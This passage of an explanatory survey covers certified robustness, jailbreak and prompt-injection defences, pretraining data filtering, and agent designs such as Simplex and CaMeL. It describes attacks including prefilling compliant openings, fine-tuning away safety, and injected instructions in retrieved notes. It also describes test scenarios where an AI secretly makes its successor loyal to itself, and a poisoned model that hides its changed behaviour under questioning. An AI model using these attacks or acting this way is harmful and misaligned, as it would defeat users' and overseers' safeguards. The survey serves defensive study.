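A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the vote shares cannot change much. Suppose a class wins a share p of the votes over all possible noise. The worst possible classifier would place its boundary as a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of size r, the winner would then keep a share of

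Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, the winner stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could reduce the winning class's share of the votes from 99% to about 63%, but a change of size 1.3 could reduce it to about 39% and reverse the result. The formula is also safe for more than two classes, because it treats all the other votes as if they went to one other class.

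Nobody can test all possible noise, so p has to be a lower confidence bound computed from a sample. Researchers commonly use 100,000 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.9%. To establish that p is at least 0.99, about 99,100 of the copies must agree. If all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No picture can get a larger certificate from that sample. With σ = 0.5, for example, the limit is about 1.9. Using a million copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ.

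More noise allows larger certificates but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), plain smoothing with noise of σ = 0.25 certified 69.0% of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00, which is beyond the limit for that much noise. With σ = 0.5, it certified 70.6% at 1.00.

The certificates also take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor of the time. Certifying all 50,000 validation pictures at that rate would take about 64 days, so they tested 500. A user who wants only a prediction can use far fewer copies, but won't get a certificate this strong.

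### Removing the noise first

Classifiers trained on clean pictures do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier, meant to remove the noise from each copy. The classifier's label for each cleaned copy counts as a vote. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as a single classifier.

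Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, make very good denoisers. Carlini and colleagues combined one with a large existing image classifier in 2022 and needed no further training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same diffusion model and classifier, and gives the classifier's ordinary ImageNet accuracy as 88.6%. The certified accuracies at three straight-line radii show the gain over the original method:

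| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 13% |

Much of the improvement at the smaller radii comes from general-purpose models that developers built for other reasons. Scaling the standard pipeline can therefore improve certified robustness too, provided developers add the voting procedure. The denoiser helps little at a radius of 3, where the noise has destroyed much of the picture.

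Denoising also adds computation, since each of the thousands of copies must pass through a large diffusion model as well as the classifier. Later methods remove the noise in several steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports that the extra steps introduce more randomness and lower clean accuracy, although voting on several denoised versions can raise certified accuracy.

### Comparing certificates

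Smoothing's 71% on ImageNet can't be compared directly with the 28% on TinyImageNet, because the two figures cover different kinds of change to an image. The ImageNet figure covers changes up to a straight-line distance of 0.5, while the TinyImageNet figure covers changes of up to 1/255 to every colour value.

As with the two CIFAR-10 radii, neither certificate covers every change that the other covers. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so changing them all equally within the smoothing radius of 0.5 can move each by only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of one brightness step. The smoothing certificate therefore covers a large change to a single value but not a one-step change to every value. The TinyImageNet certificate covers a one-step change to all 12,288 values but not a two-step change to even one.

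The certificates also differ in strength. A complete verifier or a known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate that is certain, apart from software and rounding errors. A smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each picture. That is acceptable for most purposes, but certifying a million pictures could produce up to about a thousand false certificates.

### Certificates for text

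For text, researchers define the permitted changes by listing them or limiting how many can be made. In 2019, Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace any number of words in a film review with similar words from a fixed list. There are too many combinations to test individually, but interval bounds can cover them all. Models trained on these bounds classified 75% of reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8% for normally trained models.

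Kumar and colleagues proposed a certificate against jailbreaks in 2023. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. To protect against text added to the end of a prompt, it deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If the limit is 20 and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. The added text therefore cannot get a request through if the filter would have blocked it without that text.

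This protection takes 21 checks. Protecting against tokens inserted anywhere is much harder. For a prompt of 30 tokens, of which an attacker may have inserted up to three, the number of versions is

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

Each additional check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions resemble each other.

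SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in the same year, resembles randomised smoothing more closely. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers to them show a successful jailbreak. The guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. This is plausible for the near-nonsense strings that automated attacks such as GCG produce, but a persuasive request in plain English can still work with many spelling mistakes.

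Voting can also limit prompt injection. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed a method for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model answers from each document separately, so one document can't influence how it reads another, and a final step combines the answers. Suppose ten documents produce seven votes for one answer, two for another and one for a third. An attacker who controls two documents can at worst change the count between the top two answers to 5 to 4, so the first answer still wins. An attacker who controls three could change it to 4 to 5, and the second answer would win.

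These certificates leave out much of what attackers do. Someone can rephrase a harmful request so that the filter doesn't detect it, spread it over several messages, or publish enough web pages to control most of the retrieved documents. Reading each document separately also works badly when the answer depends on combining them, and voting on short answers is hard to extend to an agent that takes a long series of actions. The proofs are useful where the system limits what an attacker can add, but in open conversation they cover only a small share of the possible attacks.

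### Whether the data limit certified accuracy

Low certified accuracy might reflect a limit in the data. Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun argued in 2024 that because classes overlap, no classifier can be right about every input, and that requiring robustness makes the unavoidable errors more common.

Suppose a single measurement separates two equally common classes. It averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can move the measurement by 0.25, the classifier is robustly right only on examples at least 0.25 from the boundary on the correct side, which make up 93.3% of the total. If the attacker can move it by 0.5, the figure falls to 84.1%. A better training method or verifier cannot raise these limits, because they come from the distributions of the two classes.

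Zhang and Sun estimated a limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 and compared it with certified results at 2/255, the best of which was then 62.84%. The competition network's 66.04% is already close to that limit, which might suggest that little further progress is possible.

However, a limit that comes from the data should apply to every classifier, whether or not its robustness can be proved. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher still classified 73.26% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack at 2/255. The best model on RobustBench reached 73.71% at 8/255, and it must be at least as robust at the smaller radius. Unless the attacks missed many adversarial examples, the estimated limit of 67.49% is too low. An error of this size would not be surprising, because it is very difficult to estimate the distribution of thousands of colour values from a limited number of pictures.

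Yang and colleagues also found in 2020 that the classes in common image collections are well separated. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by about 54/255 in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each picture by only 8/255 cannot make the two identical, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these pictures exists in principle. Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that attacks at 8/255 had made some pictures unrecognisable suggests that classes do overlap somewhat among all possible pictures, though their tests with people put the limit on robust accuracy nearer 90%.

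Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification that interval analysis cannot prove. This limit helps explain why purely interval-based training made so little progress at large radii. It does not apply to a complete verifier that checks the network after training, or to Lipschitz certificates and smoothing.

### Whether small changes are worth certifying

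Even a perfect certificate for small changes might not protect a network from the attacks it is likely to face. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers rarely have a reason to keep their changes imperceptible. An attacker can crop a banned picture, add a border or draw over it to get it past a filter, or cover a stop sign to make a car miss it.

Supporters of certification can reply that small changes also happen without an attacker. Brau and colleagues treat adversarial examples as the worst case of ordinary noise, and a guarantee against them also covers any sensor error of the same size. The methods can also handle other kinds of change if someone can describe them precisely. Ladner and colleagues describe a group of competition tasks in which a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must prove that the classifier recognises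 all of them. The proof covers a change that people would notice, but only in the forms that the second network can produce.

This reply shows that certification can be useful, but the loss of clean accuracy may still outweigh the benefit. Suppose every mistake is equally harmful and attacks always fool a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. On the competition figures, the network certified at 8/255 would make fewer mistakes than the standard one only if attackers had altered more than about 51% of the inputs. For the network certified at 2/255, the threshold is about 15%. Few systems face attacks that often, so certified training at these accuracies makes sense mainly where an error caused by an attacker does far more harm than an ordinary one.

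The trade-off is much more favourable for simple tasks. Melis and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits that had a clean accuracy of 98.85% and a certified accuracy of 93.98% against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range. Its adversarially trained teacher was only about half a percentage point more accurate on clean digits.

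## Building safeguards into pretraining

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and its developer usually adds safety training afterwards. Critics say that safety training added this late hides dangerous knowledge and habits without removing them, so an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring them back. They would rather change the pretraining text.

### Why late safety training can be shallow

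Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help" will go on to refuse, but little stops a model that begins with "Sure, here is" from finishing the harmful answer.

Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request half the time and, once it has started, finishes the answer 80% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer to 40% of such requests. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% and leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, the model gives a harmful answer to only 0.08% of them. But anyone running a downloaded model can write the opening words of a compliant answer themselves, and the model will then finish it 80% of the time.

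Further training can also undo the protection, even when nobody intends it to. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model ordinary pretraining followed by safety training. After they fine-tuned it on school maths problems, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time, nearly four times as often as before. A possible explanation comes from Jain and colleagues (2023), who suggested that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact.

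Post-training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of post-training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. It also made it harder for attackers to fool models by supplying the opening words of an answer. However, the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and further training might recover it.

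### Filtering the training data

The most direct alternative is to leave dangerous text out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their full procedure has five steps:

1. Use a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics.
2. Search every training document for these terms, and keep any document that contains fewer than two of them. Over 90% of documents pass at this stage.
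3. Run a small classifier on the rest to estimate how likely each one is to contain dangerous content.
4. Drop the documents above a chosen threshold and replace them with other text.
5. Train a model from scratch on the result, and compare it with a twin trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main pretraining documents.

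On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

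To test whether an attacker could undo the filtering, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics. The models still resisted relearning the material, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training defences had withstood. Circuit breakers, one of those defences, quickly lost their effect even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models.

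The attack used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the models' training data, and took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. But they expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the benchmark's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. This argument is weaker for knowledge in published papers, which supplied much of the team's own attack data.

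### What filters miss and what they remove

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. It did not become significantly worse at other tasks, but stricter filters mainly reduced knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

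Distribution shift can affect the filter too. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had written, and a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used a prompted classifier as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model knew slightly more about the dangerous topics than one trained without any filter. The team suspected that the model-written documents differed too much from the real ones.

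Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can save more of the useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology and had no effect on more distant subjects.

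Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though even the largest, at 1.8 billion parameters, was very small. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

Another experiment tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After the same refusal training, models with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

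Filtering the training data can't keep a user from supplying the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and put the abstract containing each answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This limitation matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models' ability to use supplied text could also be useful, since a company could give trusted scientists access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

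### Rewriting harmful text and labelling it

Filtering seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and found that a model trained only on the safest text was easier to attack than one trained on all of it. They suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any.

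Rewriting the text gave better results. A language model rewrote passages scored 1 to 3 to explain the context and the harm, for example by having a parent answer a child's question about a photograph of a lynching. It turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into short pieces of moral education. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after the same fine-tuning on maths problems.

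| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| + refusals | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + warning tags | about 8% |

The tags are special tokens scattered through harmful passages, at about 5% of positions. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure can look one token ahead and discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Maini and colleagues found that the tags worked much better when introduced during pretraining. When they introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time.

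The tags develop an idea from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. In Korbak and colleagues' preferred method, called conditional training, the model predicts each token from the earlier text and a score for how acceptable the text is:

p(next token | earlier text, score)

The model still learns from bad text but associates it with a low score, and the developer asks for a high score when using the model. Of five training objectives compared on three tasks, this one gave the best balance between acceptable text and general ability. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Chen and colleagues object that such a model still acquires harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak might bring out.

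To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from few documents. Being rude or complying with a harmful request, however, takes no special knowledge, and a model may need some exposure to such behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They also attacked models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that versions of a filtered model did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The advantage in the table may therefore not extend to an attacker trying to undo the safety training.

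### Text about AI

Pretraining data also contain a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns its behaviour from such writing. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave them questions with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

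| Pretraining text | Harmful choices | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The team had generated thousands of documents for each question in the first column, so that test was close to the training material. They wrote no documents for the held-out questions, but the improvement on those was just as large.

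The effect also survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered model after post-training, so that text did no lasting damage.

The added text lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, but scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points when the text was present throughout pretraining. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size cannot manage.

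*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) reports much less reassuring results with models of up to 110 billion parameters. Midtraining continues pretraining on documents about the desired behaviour before the usual fine-tuning. The models chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. The largest model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

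The team then changed 164 of those examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

Midtraining was also unreliable for rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may use better methods, but real fine-tuning data probably contain some examples that reward the wrong behaviour, and a safeguard that fails when 2% of the examples do so is not much use on its own.

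### Correcting mistakes and use by developers

A developer can retrain an ordinary classifier or guardrail in response to a new attack, but a mistake in a pretraining filter is much harder to correct. If the filter let dangerous text through, the only reliable way to remove that text's influence is to train the model again. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a leading AI chip, for a model far smaller than commercial ones. Adding text later is easier. When the model saw text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, it made the harmful choice 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% when the team added a tenth as much of that text at the very end of pretraining.

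Some developers already filter their pretraining data. OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data for its open-weight model, according to the company's safety document (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Developers also rely on filtering for open models trained on DNA and proteins, such as Evo 2 (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*). Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found no large developer that had published precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell how well filtering works at full scale.

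Anthropic has become more sceptical of filtering since its 2025 experiment. It now calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because the result is a single model with a fixed set of abilities, and it has explored confining sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at the company, wrote that narrow filtering had little effect on knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and that broad filtering would probably make models much less useful for science. He prefers classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A company that runs its own model can use such classifiers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

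## Designing systems that tolerate a fooled model

The classifiers that Wei prefers can fail too, since an attacker who fools the main model may also fool them. Another approach is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to design the surrounding software so that this does little harm. This doesn't require changing the weights, so developers can use a model from the standard pipeline.

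### A safe backup for an untrusted controller

Control engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. They wanted to try out new, complicated controllers on machines that could hurt people if the controller failed. In the 1990s, Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

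- A complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A safe controller is much simpler and only has to keep the machine out of danger.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup can be very basic. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

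The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a vehicle is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, the complex controller might accelerate between checks. At 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would travel 1.0 metres before the next check and then need 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup if the vehicle is less than about 11.4 metres from the wall.

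This calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Even if the controller were a neural network under attack, the vehicle would still stop in time, as long as the distance sensor, the monitor and the brakes worked.

Later versions relaxed some of the original requirements. Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks while the system runs. In its case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, yet the design provably prevented collisions. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to return control to the network and retrain it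 after a takeover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines controlled with the help of large general-purpose models.

Simplex works when engineers can separate safe states from unsafe ones and have a backup that can always reach a safe state. For a vehicle near a wall, distance and speed determine whether it is safe and whether the backup can still stop it in time. An assistant that handles email has no comparable boundary between safe and unsafe states, and no backup can recall a sent message. Designers of such agents therefore have to build in a check on each action before it happens.

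### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An ordinary agent receives the user's request and everything it retrieves as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, regards this as the root cause of prompt injection, because nobody knows how to make a model reliably obey one part of a text and ignore instructions in another.

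In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without reading their contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds checks on where the data go. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the system retrieves any data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line and records where every value came from.

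Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The program might look like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
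send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the wrong address. With only the two models, the assistant would then send the document to a stranger. CaMeL's interpreter catches the problem at the last line. The address has a label that gives the notes as its source, and the document has a label that lists who may read it. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the user's policy for email, which could be:

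- If the address belongs to a trusted contact who may read the document, send it.
- If the address is unknown, ask the user.
- If the recipient may not read the document, refuse.

The check gives the same result however badly the quarantined model was fooled, but the notes also supplied the document's name. If they named the wrong document and Bob was allowed to read it, the policy would still let it through.

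Labels also have to carry over when the system combines data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Ann and Carla may read another, only Ann may read a summary of both.

### The exact guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a new one. An agent is CaMeL-secure under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and the interpreter enforces S on every tool call.

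The guarantee is therefore only as strong as S. If S is empty, sending Bob's document to a stranger doesn't violate the guarantee, because the plan already included an email and only the address changed.

The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies. For instance, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an untrusted message meets some condition. If the message doesn't meet it, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the message determined the outcome. A proof about the interpreter's code could rule out such errors.

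The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a group of agents. When one agent gives another a task, the second treats the message as a trusted instruction from its user, even if part of the message came from an untrusted database. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that if agents can pass on what they read, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity, even when each agent has it individually. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

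### Tasks completed and computation used

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. It measures security by adding injected instructions to these tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences for agents based on GPT-4o, including its own filter, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns.

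| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Filter | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The figures used here for CaMeL come from its developers, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. By these figures, CaMeL loses about 29 percentage points without an attack and gains slightly under one.

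The filter appears to be the better choice, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves criticise the benchmark for its weak attacks. A filter that stops all of them may still miss a stronger one, as many of the defences in earlier sections did. CaMeL's protection, by contrast, does not depend on recognising an attack.

Other reports give different completion rates for CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in that test. CaMeL's security result varies much less across reports than its completion rate, which seems to depend heavily on the model and setup.

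CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median AgentDojo task takes 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and prompt-based defences. Tallam and Miller estimate that a task requiring the quarantined model to read ten emails could take more than ten seconds, which is too long for many customer-service chatbots.

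CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

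The same team adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and measured how many attacks succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The design did not measurably improve GPT-5.5's security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

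Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what a successful attack could do. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an injected instruction, and an unprotected model follows 2% of them. One attack then succeeds in every 50,000 tasks. In those 50,000 tasks, CaMeL would prevent that attack but, at a loss of 13.4 points, leave about 6,700 more tasks unfinished. That isn't worthwhile for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but it could be for an agent that makes payments, and attackers would also target such an agent more often.

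### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures to complete a task happened because the agent had to settle its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer would be correct whatever the data contain. A request to complete today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. But if the agent chooses its actions based on the list, anyone who can add an item can direct the agent.

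FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft, relaxes the separation. It plans one step at a time and hides data only when reading them would restrict what the agent may do next. When it needs information from hidden text, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer may be false, but it can't contain an instruction.

With its policy enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Without policy checks, FIDES was open to attack like every other design the team tested.

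Labels can also spread too far. If one untrusted email makes a whole conversation untrusted, the agent may be unable to do anything useful. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* calls for principled rules on when a system can safely relax a label.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an especially hard case because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance that covers what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

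The team reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the design. With the design, the system solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first attempt. A user would get the higher success rate only with a reliable way to tell which attempt had worked. Untrusted content on the screen can still mislead the system into taking the wrong branch, and ordinary policies help little because the same click can do different things.

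### Building narrower agents

Many products don't need a general-purpose agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think such agents probably can't offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend limiting each agent so that untrusted input it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to do this and apply them to ten products, from a customer-service chatbot to a programming agent.

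| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What untrusted input can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | No later action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | The content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
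| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the data, and the privileged model handles only variables | The values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

For example, an assistant might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Under the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is included in the email, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice. The assistant is safer because it can do less, but it would need another component to answer a follow-up question about an unusual charge.

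### Who writes the policies and approves the exceptions

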